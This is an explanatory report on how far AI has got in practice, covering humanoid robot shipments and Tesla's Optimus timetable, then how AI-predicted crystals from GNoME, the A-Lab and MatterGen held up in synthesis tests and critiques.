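In China, UBTech has tested its Walker S humanoids in car plants. Counterpoint Research ranked the company fourth in the world by humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. Counterpoint puts third-placed Galbot at just over 1,100 robots, so UBTech probably shipped no more than that. The ranking covers every use, from factories to reception desks, so it doesn't show how many of UBTech's robots work on car lines or how their output compares with a person's.

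Epoch AI found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people across the tasks it reviewed. It argues that speed is not the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, those 20 hours equal a little under seven hours of human work, which is close to a full shift, but at a tenth they equal only two. The robots with the strongest commercial records, such as Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, are much faster than this typical range.

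### Where the humanoids went

The research firm IDC (2026) estimates that companies shipped more than 18,000 humanoids in 2025. More than 85% went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In the first half of 2026, shipments reached almost 25,000, according to IDC figures reported by Sellers. About 70% went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30%, or roughly 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025.

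Other counts differ. Counterpoint estimates just over 22,000 shipments for the same six months. TechNode (2026) gives a total of about 19,100 and reports that more than 70% were for industrial and commercial uses. That would be over 13,000 robots, nearly twice IDC's figure for real-world work, even though TechNode's total is smaller.

The counts most likely differ because they use different definitions of work. A shopping centre that rents a humanoid to greet visitors is a commercial customer, but an analyst could also class the robot as an exhibit. A company that buys humanoids to record training data is an industrial customer, although its robots produce nothing else. In all three counts, shipments grew roughly fourfold or more in a year and Chinese companies dominate the market. The counts are much weaker evidence of how many humanoids do useful work.

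Conventional robots are far more common than humanoids. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics counts a record five million industrial robots in use in 2025, including more than 600,000 installed that year. The federation expects factories to install 655,000 more in 2026. At that rate, factories would add more than 40 conventional robots for every humanoid that IDC counts as entering real-world work.

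This comparison measures how much factories rely on each type of machine, but not progress in AI. Most of the five million robots follow fixed programs, so they can't do many of the jobs that humanoid makers are aiming for. Humanoid shipments are also a poor measure of how many robots use learned policies, because many of those robots, including warehouse arms, aren't humanoids.

### The Optimus timetable

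Promises about Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, have been unusually specific, so they can be checked against what happened. Morris's *Tesla’s humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* (2024) recorded the first delays. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) compared later promises with Elon Musk's own account of how little the robots were doing. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) covered the plan to start production. Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on the first months of output.

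| Date | Promise or claim | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tesla will make a humanoid | Tesla built prototypes, but a person was steering the one in a laundry-folding video that Musk posted in 2024 | Morris |
| April 2024 | Robots at work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024; deliveries to other companies in 2025 | In July 2024, Musk moved these dates to 2025 and 2026 | Morris |
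| June 2024 | Two robots already work autonomously in a factory; a thousand or more will by 2025 | In January 2026, Musk said Optimus was not in use in the factories "in a material way" | Electrek |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025, with several thousand doing useful things by the end of the year | Tesla missed the target, and Electrek found no evidence of even hundreds | Electrek |
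| January 2026 | Tesla will unveil the third version by March and start production by the end of the year | Tesla postponed the unveiling but started production on time | Electrek, Electrek |
| April 2026 | Production will start in late July or August, with no target for volume | Output reached several hundred a week in August | Electrek, Lambert |
| October 2026 | Early production has begun in Fremont, California; outside deliveries will start around the end of 2027; hands, durability and AI still need work | Not yet due | Lambert |

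Musk's predictions became more cautious and more accurate once Tesla was close to production. In January 2026, he warned that early output would be "agonizingly slow" (Fortune, 2026). In April, he declined to predict a volume because the robot has about 10,000 unique parts and a shortage of any one could delay production.

Optimus also shows why the number of robots built is a poor measure of the number at work. Most of those built by September were for Tesla's own testing, training and data collection. The few in its factories did specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. In October, Musk said Tesla needed 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and generate training data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Tesla could therefore build 20,000 robots, more than the whole industry shipped in 2025, without selling any.

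Press reports on the October announcement differed in emphasis. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reported that customer shipments could be ready by the next year. In the Chinese outlet Huxiu, 易 (2026) stressed in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that nobody should expect large sales in 2027. Tesla said in its quarterly report that its first production-quality robots had come off the line, but it left Optimus's capacity blank and gave no figures for the robot's output, orders or revenue.

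Tesla has installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year. Musk said reaching this rate would take at least another year. The hand is the hardest part, because its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear. Musk also said Tesla had to make sure the robot would not wear out after a month of use. His latest estimate, reported on December 4 in EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, is consistent with the October one.

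### The machine a factory could buy instead

Robot makers usually compare a humanoid with a human worker, but a factory manager can also buy a machine designed for the job, or rearrange the job so that an ordinary robot arm can do it. Even if a humanoid costs less than a worker, it is a bad purchase if a conveyor belt could do the same job for less.

Suppose a warehouse pays a worker 25 cents for each tote moved along a route, and a rented humanoid would do it for 15 cents. A conveyor costs $50,000 a year however much it carries. If the warehouse moves a million totes a year, the conveyor costs five cents per tote, well below the humanoid's price. At 100,000 totes it costs 50 cents per tote, and the humanoid is the cheapest of the three. The conveyor and the humanoid cost the same at about 333,000 totes. With these invented prices, the humanoid makes sense only on routes that carry too few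 totes, or are too likely to change, to justify a conveyor.

Car factories have already automated many of their busiest routes. At BMW's Spartanburg plant, robot arms do the welding and automated carts bring almost all the parts to the line in the body shop. According to Carscoops, Ben Armstrong, who directs a research centre on industry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". BMW describes humanoids as a complement to its existing automation.

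The case for humanoids rests on jobs that existing automation doesn't do. Epoch AI notes that cheaper, more general robots could bring automation to smaller businesses that can't justify a custom assembly line. Figure argues that fixed automation could not do the new logistics job at BMW, because parts and carts never arrive in exactly the same position.

This may well be true of fixed automation, but a robot doesn't need legs to see and adjust. A wheeled robot with two arms could run a similar learned policy. Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, has said that hands are useful in factories but that "it's not clear that legs are". The research firm Gartner expects wheeled, purpose-built robots to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now. Legs would be worth their extra cost and risk of falling at sites with stairs or steps that the owner can't remove.

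A humanoid could also justify a higher price by switching between jobs, since a purpose-built machine stands idle when its one job runs out. Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 and only unloads boxes. Testing this advantage would require a customer to give the same robot several jobs and record how long each change took and how much work the robot finished afterwards. BMW's pilot did not test it, because Figure 02 spent the whole project loading sheet metal and a new model took on the next job.

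## From a predicted crystal to a compound that can be made

Unlike a robot that has not yet been put to work, a predicted crystal may exist only as a data file, so the first test is whether anyone can make it. Prediction programs usually assess whether a crystal's energy is low enough that it should not break up into other substances, which is easier than determining whether it can be made.

### Formation energy and the convex hull

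The energies in most databases of predicted crystals come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that calculates the energy of an arrangement of atoms from the density of its electrons. This is far easier than tracking every electron separately. Nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, so every practical version of DFT is an approximation.

To calculate a crystal's formation energy, researchers subtract the energies of the pure elements from its total energy and divide by the number of atoms. A negative value means that combining the elements lowers their energy. To be thermodynamically stable, the compound must also have a lower energy than any mixture of other substances that the same atoms could form.

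Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −600 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, and a program proposes a new compound, A₃B. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A, which has a formation energy of zero, so the average would be −300 meV per atom. If DFT gives A₃B a formation energy of −280 meV per atom, it can lower its energy by splitting into AB and A, so it is unstable by 20 meV per atom. At −320 meV, it would be stable by 20 meV per atom.

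On a graph of formation energy against composition, the −300 meV point lies on a straight line from pure A to AB. The convex hull consists of the lowest such lines across all the known compounds of a set of elements. A compound on the hull is predicted to be stable, and one above it is predicted to break down. A compound with a negative formation energy can still lie above the hull. In Bartel's *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids*, this was true of about 55% of the roughly 85,000 compounds examined from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results.

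The hull also moves as researchers consider more compounds. If someone later computes A₂B at −500 meV, the line from A to A₂B passes through −375 meV at A₃B's composition. A₃B, at −320 meV, is then 55 meV above the hull, although its own energy has not changed.

### How GNoME reached 2.2 million

The Google program that identified 2.2 million crystals in 2023 is called GNoME, short for "graph networks for materials exploration". *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) explains that GNoME first generated more than a billion candidates by replacing some or all of the atoms of one element in known crystals with atoms of another. In a separate search, it started from a chemical formula alone and tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms.

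DFT is too slow to run on a billion crystals, so neural networks did the first sorting. A graph network represents each atom in a crystal as a point and links atoms that are close together. At first, each point records only the atom's element. The network then updates every point several times using information from its neighbours, so that each point comes to reflect the atom's surroundings. Finally, it estimates the energy of the whole crystal.

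The researchers ran DFT on the most promising candidates, added the results to the training data and trained the networks again. Over six rounds, the networks' average error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom. By the end, DFT confirmed more than 80% of the structures the networks had picked as stable, up from less than 6% at the start. Merchant and colleagues call this share the "hit rate". It measures how often the slower DFT calculations agreed with the networks' fast predictions, though readers could mistake it for a laboratory success rate.

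The 2.2 million structures were stable compared with the materials in earlier databases. Many of them competed with one another, as A₃B and A₂B do. Both fall below the original line, but only A₂B stays on the hull when both are included. When the researchers put all of GNoME's structures on one hull, 381,000 new ones remained, or about one in six. This is the better count of GNoME's stable predictions. Later discoveries could reduce it, just as GNoME's structures pushed at least 5,000 earlier entries off the hull.

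Merchant and colleagues also checked the results by recomputing the two- and three-element compounds with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% remained stable. They also found that 736 of GNoME's structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. These matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

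### Why a compound on the hull may not form

The databases give energies at absolute zero, but chemists make most of these compounds in furnaces. Heat favours arrangements that atoms can adopt in many different ways. At temperature T, the most stable arrangement is roughly the one with the lowest E − TS, where E is the energy and S is the entropy, a measure of how many ways the atoms can adopt that arrangement.

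The effect of disorder on stability can be larger than the energy margins on the convex hull. If equal amounts of two elements mix at random on one kind of site, the entropy rises by k ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C, this lowers the free energy by about 76 meV per site, or 38 meV per atom if half the crystal's atoms are on such sites. If DFT favours the ordered version by 20 meV per atom, the disordered version would therefore be more stable at that temperature.

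Computed energies also contain errors. Bartel cites an average error of 250 meV per atom in the formation energies of 252 two-element compounds, which fell to 54 meV after researchers corrected for known biases. Errors partly cancel when researchers compare similar compounds. The average error for 135 reactions between oxides was 24 meV, still more than the 20 meV that decided the outcome for A₃B.

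Errors can also make real compounds look unstable. *Computational and experimental investigation for new transition metal selenides and sulfides* (Narayan, Rubeck and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 40% of 106 known compounds in the chemical families it studied lay on the computed hull. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Materials Project lists 21 silica structures within 10 meV of the hull, and that cristobalite, a common form of silica, is not one of them.

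A predicted structure may also be unable to hold its shape. DFT searches for an arrangement in which the forces on the atoms balance, but that balance can be unstable, like that of a ball on a ridge. The slightest vibration will then send the atoms into a different arrangement. Researchers can test for this by computing how the crystal vibrates.

Even a truly stable compound may have no known synthesis route. Its atoms may move too slowly to form it at the temperatures where it is stable, or another compound may form first and use up the ingredients. A material can also exist without being the most stable form. Diamond has a slightly higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms can't easily rearrange.

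### Elements that share a site

In a crystal with compositional disorder, two or more elements share one kind of site at random. Standard DFT calculations put a definite atom in each position, so the databases contain only ordered structures. For example, chemists have made a copper germanium sulfide in which copper and germanium share a site. A program could propose many ordered versions of it, each with the copper and germanium atoms in a different pattern. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls these the "ordered children" of a "disordered parent". A chemist who tries to make one of the children may get the disordered parent instead.

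Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, built a model that estimates, from the chemical formula alone, the chance that elements share a site in a crystal. They trained it on the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, in which 47% of the structures have some kind of disorder. They removed structures measured under unusual conditions and those with other kinds of disorder, which left about 119,000. Elements shared a site in 35% of these.

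The model represents each element as a list of numbers that describes its chemistry, weighted by the element's share of the formula. A neural network processes these lists in sequence and outputs a probability of disorder. The network needs the whole formula because similarity between elements is a poor guide on its own, even though similar elements are the most likely to mix. It was right about 90% of the structures that the researchers had held back from training. A model that always predicted "ordered" would have been right about 65%.

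Jakob and colleagues then applied the model to GNoME's structures and classed 80% to 84% as probably disordered, compared with 39% to 47% of the Materials Project's structures that were not in the experimental database. GNoME's structures tend to contain more elements, which gives similar elements more chances to mix.

The lower figure in each range comes from a stricter threshold, at which the model wrongly flagged just under 5% of ordered compounds in the original test. If that error rate held for GNoME, false alarms could explain very little of the 80%. However, GNoME's formulas are unlike the training data, and the researchers warn that this makes the estimate much less certain. They also ran the model on ten GNoME structures that other chemists had already judged artificially ordered, and it flagged nine. This doesn't show how often the model would wrongly flag an ordered GNoME compound,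 because none of the ten was clearly ordered.

Disorder can change a material's properties, but it doesn't make the material useless, and battery researchers sometimes want it. In its announcement of the work, the University of Bayreuth warned that the vast majority of materials in the database could have markedly different properties from those predicted. According to the paper, however, calculations on the ordered version can still give some idea of how the disordered material behaves.

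### Thirty-four attempts in Florida

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) is one of the few direct tests of the public databases. The University of Florida team tried to make 34 three-element compounds that the Materials Project or two similar databases, OQMD and Alexandria, placed on or near the hull.

The team used arc melting, which is quick and cheap. They melted pieces of the pure elements together under argon with an electric arc, then flipped and remelted each sample several times. They also heated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week. To identify the products, they compared each sample's X-ray pattern with the patterns expected from ordered and disordered crystals.

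| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same formula and a slightly higher computed energy | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Products that the team could not identify, without the predicted structure | 4 |

Eight of the 34 targets formed the predicted ordered structure or a close variant. Three of the eight were already known. The team had used the databases to screen out known compounds, but found the papers reporting these three only later, in a more thorough search.

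Three others, ZrPt₅Si, TiPt₅Si and GdPt₂Ge, were new by the team's strict standard, which requires that the predicted structure be ordered and that nobody had reported the compound. Each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight after the week of heating. The remaining two were partly new. A 1974 paper had listed YCoSi₃ without giving its structure, and YAl₃Cu₂ has a structure that chemists already knew from a different ratio of the same elements. By the strict standard, the success rate was three in 34, or about 9%.

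Predicted disorder was a strong sign that a target would not form as predicted. Jakob and colleagues' model gave 14 of the targets a more than 50% chance of disorder, and none of the 14 formed as predicted. If the model's predictions had been unrelated to the outcomes, the chance of all eight successes falling among the other 20 targets would have been about 0.7%. Jakob and colleagues had already used the 50% threshold, so the Florida team did not have to tune it to their own results.

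However, X-ray data could not show whether three of the 14 had formed the ordered structure. In two of these, it was unclear whether iron and cobalt had mixed. The two elements are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost identically, so the ordered and disordered structures fit the data equally well. If all three had formed the ordered structure, the comparison would be three of 14 against eight of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

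The databases also conflicted. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For two platinum compounds, the values from OQMD and Alexandria differed by about 100 meV per atom, so at least one value for each must have been badly wrong.

The team then looked for a simple filter that would have picked out the successes. They kept targets with a predicted disorder below 20%, a position below the OQMD hull and a structure that was stable in vibration calculations. Eight of the 11 targets that passed the filter formed, compared with none of the 23 that failed it.

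The filter could save laboratories a lot of wasted work, and it requires no new DFT calculations. But the team found it using the same 34 results on which they report its success. With several possible criteria and thresholds, a researcher who already knows the outcomes can often find a combination that separates successes from failures. Each of the three criteria has a physical rationale, which makes pure luck less likely, but the filter still needs a test on new targets, including some it rejects. Even without this problem, eight successes out of 11 is compatible with a true success rate from about 39% to 94%. Only three of the 11 were new compounds.

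Failing this test also doesn't prove that a compound can't be made. Arc-melted samples cool quickly, which can freeze atoms in a disordered arrangement. Two samples were still disordered after a week at 1,000 °C, but they might become ordered at a lower temperature given much more time.

### Why success rates range from 0% to 94%

Other researchers have had much better and much worse results. The best came from Gautier, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction and accelerated laboratory discovery of previously unknown 18-electron ABX compounds*. They studied one family of compounds, in which three elements combine in equal amounts and have 18 outer electrons between them. Chemists had made only 83 of the 483 possible members. The team predicted that 54 of the missing ones were stable, and made 15 of the 16 they attempted.

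| Study | Targets | Formed | New by the Florida standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | One well-understood family | 15 of 16 | 15 |
| Prein and colleagues | Oxides from databases, ranked by how makeable they looked | 7 of 16 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | Compounds on or near the database hulls | 8 of 34 | 3 |
| Narayan and colleagues | Sulfides and selenides of element combinations with no known three-element compound | 0 of 15 | 0 |

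Gautier and colleagues' targets had many known relatives, which helped the team choose what to compute. They first checked that their method gave the right answer for 44 known compounds, then compared each candidate with about 40 structure types and with competing compounds. They also tried to make nine compounds that they had predicted to be unstable, and could not make any of them. This control shows that the calculations separated good targets from bad ones, and that the laboratory could not make just any compound in the family.

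The six targets that they made as pure samples were also at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, compared with a median of about 25 meV for the eight Florida successes. An error of 24 meV could reverse many of the Florida predictions but would not affect those for the six.

The success rate of 15 in 16 depends on some counting choices. Nine of the 15 compounds formed only in mixtures with other substances. The team also failed to make InNiBi, which they describe as very weakly stable but do not include among their stable predictions. Counting it would make the result 15 of 17, still far better than in the other studies.

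Narayan and colleagues deliberately chose a harder search, covering 27 combinations of elements for which the experimental database listed no three-element compound. To avoid missing any compounds, they accepted candidates up to 100 meV above the hull, and they estimated beforehand that only 5% to 10% of such candidates would be real. At those rates, 15 attempts would all fail between 21% and 46% of the time, so it is not very surprising that all 15 of theirs did. However, one of the failures, LaFeSe₂, was predicted to be stable by 176 meV per atom, so a large margin, though helpful, does not guarantee that a compound can be made.

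The Florida results also suggest that element combinations with no known compounds are unlikely to yield any. Ten of the team's targets came from such combinations, and none formed, although most of the ten also had high predicted disorder. Chemists may have tried some of these combinations before and never published their failures.

Prein and colleagues trained a model to recognise which compounds in the Materials Project had already been made, using each compound's formula and structure rather than its distance from the hull. In a test on compounds held back from training, 76% of the model's picks had been made, compared with 53% of the compounds within 50 meV of the hull. They then applied the model to 4.4 million structures and selected 24 oxides to make.

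Eight of the 24 samples stuck to their crucibles, so the researchers could not analyse them. The published success rate of seven in 16, or 44%, excludes these samples. Counting them as failures gives 29%, which is more relevant to a laboratory deciding how many attempts to plan. The whole experiment took only three days, however, and an earlier version of the model that used only formulas had failed in all nine attempts.

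Six of the seven successes had been reported before, even though the researchers had tried to exclude known compounds. The seventh made up only 3.3% of its sample. A model that learns from compounds chemists have made will tend to favour familiar chemistry, which makes its targets more likely to form but also more likely to have been made already. Similarly, of the eight targets that the Florida team chose partly for low predicted disorder, five formed, but none was new by the strict standard. The team's three new compounds all came from a list it had not screened for disorder.

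These studies differ in their chemistry, synthesis methods and rules for counting, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that AI will turn predictions into real materials only if researchers combine it with deep chemical insight. Gautier and colleagues' success fits this view, because chemical knowledge led them to a promising family before they computed anything. But a model can also learn some of that knowledge from data. Jakob and colleagues gave their model no rule about which elements mix, yet it would have flagged 14 of the Florida team's 26 failures without rejecting any of the team's eight successes.

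## When a material counts as new and useful

A chemist who makes a predicted compound may learn that someone else made it decades ago, or that it has no use. Whether the compound counts as a discovery depends on the standard, and people use at least four.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| New to a database | A particular list doesn't include the compound |
| New composition | Nobody has reported these elements in these proportions |
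| New structure type | No known compound has its atoms arranged in this pattern |
| Useful material | Measurements show that the compound does a job well enough for someone to choose it |

A compound can be new to a database simply because the database is incomplete. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that even the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database lacks many known compounds, especially disordered ones.

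New compositions are also easy to produce, because some compounds mix in any proportion. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, form a continuous series of mixed crystals. A chemist could replace 13.7% of the sodium with potassium and perhaps be the first to report that composition, without learning anything surprising. The structure type would not be new, because the potassium atoms take the places of sodium atoms.

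Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* that chemists usually call a compound a material only once it has shown some use. Yet Google DeepMind announced GNoME in 2023 under the headline "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning" (404 Media, *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*). A chemist could take that to mean millions of useful substances, but the evidence was mainly calculations that the compounds would be stable. Much of the dispute over AI and materials has been about which standard such wording implies.

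### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab in Berkeley went further than GNoME by making physical samples. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. For each target, software proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published recipes for similar compounds. A recipe succeeded if the target made up more than half of the product by weight. If none succeeded, another program used the results to choose new recipes. The lab tried 355 recipes, and 37% succeeded.

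One target that needed the second program was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate. At 800 °C, the first recipes all produced the same two intermediate compounds. Combining these into the target would release only 8 meV per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The program searched for ingredients that might avoid them and found a route through a different intermediate, which would release 77 meV per atom in forming the target. The resulting sample was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉.

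Szymanski and colleagues described all 58 target materials as new to the laboratory, meaning that the programs that proposed recipes had not trained on them. They claimed discovery in the ordinary sense for only 52 of these, writing that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had reported making them.

### What X-rays can tell apart

The A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction. Each layer of atoms in a crystal reflects some of the X-rays that hit it, and the reflections reinforce one another only at certain angles. A powder contains tiny crystals facing in every direction, so the detector records a peak at each of these angles. Bragg's law gives the angles: λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the X-ray wavelength, d is the distance over which the layers repeat, and θ is the angle between the X-rays and the layers. Instruments report the angle as 2θ.

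X-ray diffraction can reveal whether two elements share a site in a crystal. In the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, layers in which all the metal atoms are magnesium alternate with layers in which half are nickel. The pattern repeats every 4.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), so X-rays with the common wavelength of 1.54 ångströms produce a peak at 21.1°. If the magnesium and nickel mix at random, all the layers are alike on average, the pattern repeats every 2.1 ångströms, and the peak disappears. Leeman and colleagues found no such peak in the A-Lab's data. They concluded that the sample belonged to a series of mixed magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists had studied for years.

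The method fails when two elements scatter X-rays about equally, as iron and cobalt did in the Florida samples. Tin and antimony also scatter X-rays about equally, and one of the A-Lab's targets was an oxide of lead, tin and antimony. The calculated patterns of its ordered and disordered versions are almost identical, so the X-ray data couldn't show whether the A-Lab had made the new ordered version or the disordered one, which chemists had reported in the 1980s.

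Automated analysis software adjusts a model of the sample until the calculated pattern resembles the measured one. A good fit shows that the sample could be the target material, but it can hide the possibility that a mixture of known compounds might fit just as well. Leeman and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims a new material to test the known alternatives too.

### The case against the A-Lab's claim

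Leeman and colleagues, including senior members Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London, reviewed 43 products, two of which the A-Lab's team had obtained only after regrinding or reheating samples by hand. The critics counted 36 that the team had claimed as full successes and found at least one error in the analysis of 35.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the A-Lab's products was new when its paper came out. In 24 cases, they saw no evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known. Three compounds were already in the experimental database. Five products were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. In eight cases, the structure the team fitted to the data was not the one it had predicted. Eighteen fits were too poor to prove much, some because they missed strong peaks.

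CaFe₂P₂O₉ was the only one of the 36 in which they found no error. However, mineralogists reported the same compound in 2023 as a natural mineral, crocobelonite. They published first, but their report appeared after the A-Lab's team had submitted its paper, so the laboratory had found its recipe independently.

The critics lacked the raw data and had to trace the X-ray patterns from published graphs, so they did not present their own fits as definitive. But later work supports their main objection. Yamazaki and colleagues wrote a program that searches for known disordered versions of ordered structures. They combined its results with the critics' manual search and counted such versions for 22 of 35 A-Lab successes, including three that the critics had not matched to a database entry.

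### What the correction changed

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

The team also re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. It confirmed 36 of those successes and judged four inconclusive, so the success rate fell from 71% to 63%.

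The explanation of "novel" fits the original phrase "new to the lab", but not the statement that 52 targets had no previous synthesis reports. The supplement to the corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, lists publications on the same or related compounds for at least 25 of the 57 targets. Other chemists had described one of these targets, K₄MgFe₃(PO₄)₅, under that exact formula in 2008.

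The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 that the critics examined, and the A-Lab's team and the critics applied different standards. The team had accepted disordered versions of some targets, so it could count a disordered sample as a success even though a chemist who wants the predicted ordered crystal would count it as a failure. The team's figure of 36 is the number of compounds made, and the correction does not state how many were new to science.

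The A-Lab's automated campaign still made most of its targets, at about two a day. That is a substantial achievement, since software chose the recipes and robots did nearly all the work. But its 63% success rate is a poor guide to how often the A-Lab could make truly new compounds, because chemists had already made many of the targets or disordered versions of them. The Florida team's 9% success rate reflects a much stricter standard.

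Szymanski and colleagues also tracked the A-Lab's equipment for much longer than the 17 days. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, its error rate averaged about 3.9% and generally fell. Most errors were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, and each one paused the task until a person stepped in. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples.

### Ten random crystals from GNoME

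Cheetham and Seshadri argue that an important prediction should be novel, credible (meaning that someone could make the compound), and at least potentially useful. They found "scant evidence" of GNoME compounds that were all three.

They first looked through 250 entries in a smaller public collection, then picked ten at random from the full list of 384,870 stable structures. All ten matched structures chemists already knew. One of them, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, contains five elements, but hafnium and zirconium are so alike that they would almost certainly share sites, and niobium probably would too. The crystal would then have the same structure as a known nitride of zirconium and iridium.

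Ten crystals is a small sample. Even if 26% of the listed crystals had new structures, ten chosen at random would include none about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with as many as 100,000 new structures. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the list to include some strikingly novel compounds, though they had yet to find one.

Their analysis of the full list is stronger evidence. Many crystals have a centre of symmetry, a point through which every atom has a matching partner on the opposite side. The four most common symmetry classes in GNoME's list, which cover about 34% of its structures, all lack one. Among the 24 most common classes in the experimental database, only one lacks a centre, and it covers 1% of structures. Giving similar elements separate sites lowers a crystal's symmetry, so this pattern is expected if many of GNoME's structures are artificially ordered. The pattern also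 fits Jakob and colleagues' estimate that at least 80% of GNoME's structures are probably disordered.

Usefulness was a separate problem. More than 41,000 of GNoME's entries, or about 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Actinium is also scarce, as a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. GNoME's developers suggested that some compounds could serve as lithium conductors in batteries. These compounds contain ions such as iodide, which let lithium move easily but usually break down at battery voltages.

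DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper. It said that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures, and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. The first point is fair, since substitution was GNoME's main published method. The independent syntheses make GNoME's predictions more credible, but they don't show that GNoME led anyone to those compounds, or that the compounds are useful. Hundreds is also a tiny share of the total. A 2026 review, *From prediction to realization*, stresses this by contrasting the several hundred AI-identified structures that chemists had made with the millions that they had not.

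Cheetham and Seshadri accept that GNoME produces credible overall compositions, and they consider the underlying approach sound. But they object to describing a list of proposed compounds as an enormous expansion in known materials.

### MatterGen's showcase compound

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, generates crystal structures to fit a requested property. To demonstrate it, the developers chose a predicted oxide of tantalum and chromium, TaCr₂O₆, that was supposed to be extremely hard. They made a sample, reported that the two metals shared sites in the crystal, and measured its bulk modulus, or resistance to compression from all sides, at 169 gigapascals.

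*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) showed that the sample had the same structure as a compound that chemists first reported in 1971. The older compound contains equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and MatterGen's training data included it.

Juelsholt also reanalysed the published X-ray data. The developers had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions of the metals. When the analysis included realistic vibrations, the shared sites were 43% tantalum and 57% chromium. The sample was therefore closer to the 1971 compound than to the predicted one, which would have been one-third tantalum.

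The exact formula TaCr₂O₆ may have been new, but only in the way that a new mixture of sodium and potassium chloride would be. The known compound has a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, about 7% higher than the developers measured for TaCr₂O₆. The difference is small and the samples were different, so this doesn't prove that the older compound is better, but the developers' measurement gives no reason to switch from it.

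This case involves one compound, and Juelsholt did not contact the developers before publishing. He found no earlier reports of MatterGen's other public proposals, apart from some iron-based oxides that the developers had already flagged as probably disordered. MatterGen may therefore produce many new compositions. But its automatic novelty check failed on the compound the developers chose as their showcase, missing a close match in its own reference data.

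### Searching for new structure types

Proposing a new structure type is harder than putting new elements into an old one. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a new type in the compounds GdNiSn₄ and LuNiSn₄. The researchers found it by growing crystals, without AI. The structure is made of alternating slabs of two familiar kinds, so they argue that a program with enough chemical knowledge should have been able to derive it.

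They tested this with MatterGen and another generative program, DiffCSP++. Both received the chemical formula, and DiffCSP++ also received information about the crystal's symmetry. Neither produced the correct structure within the number of attempts the team allowed.

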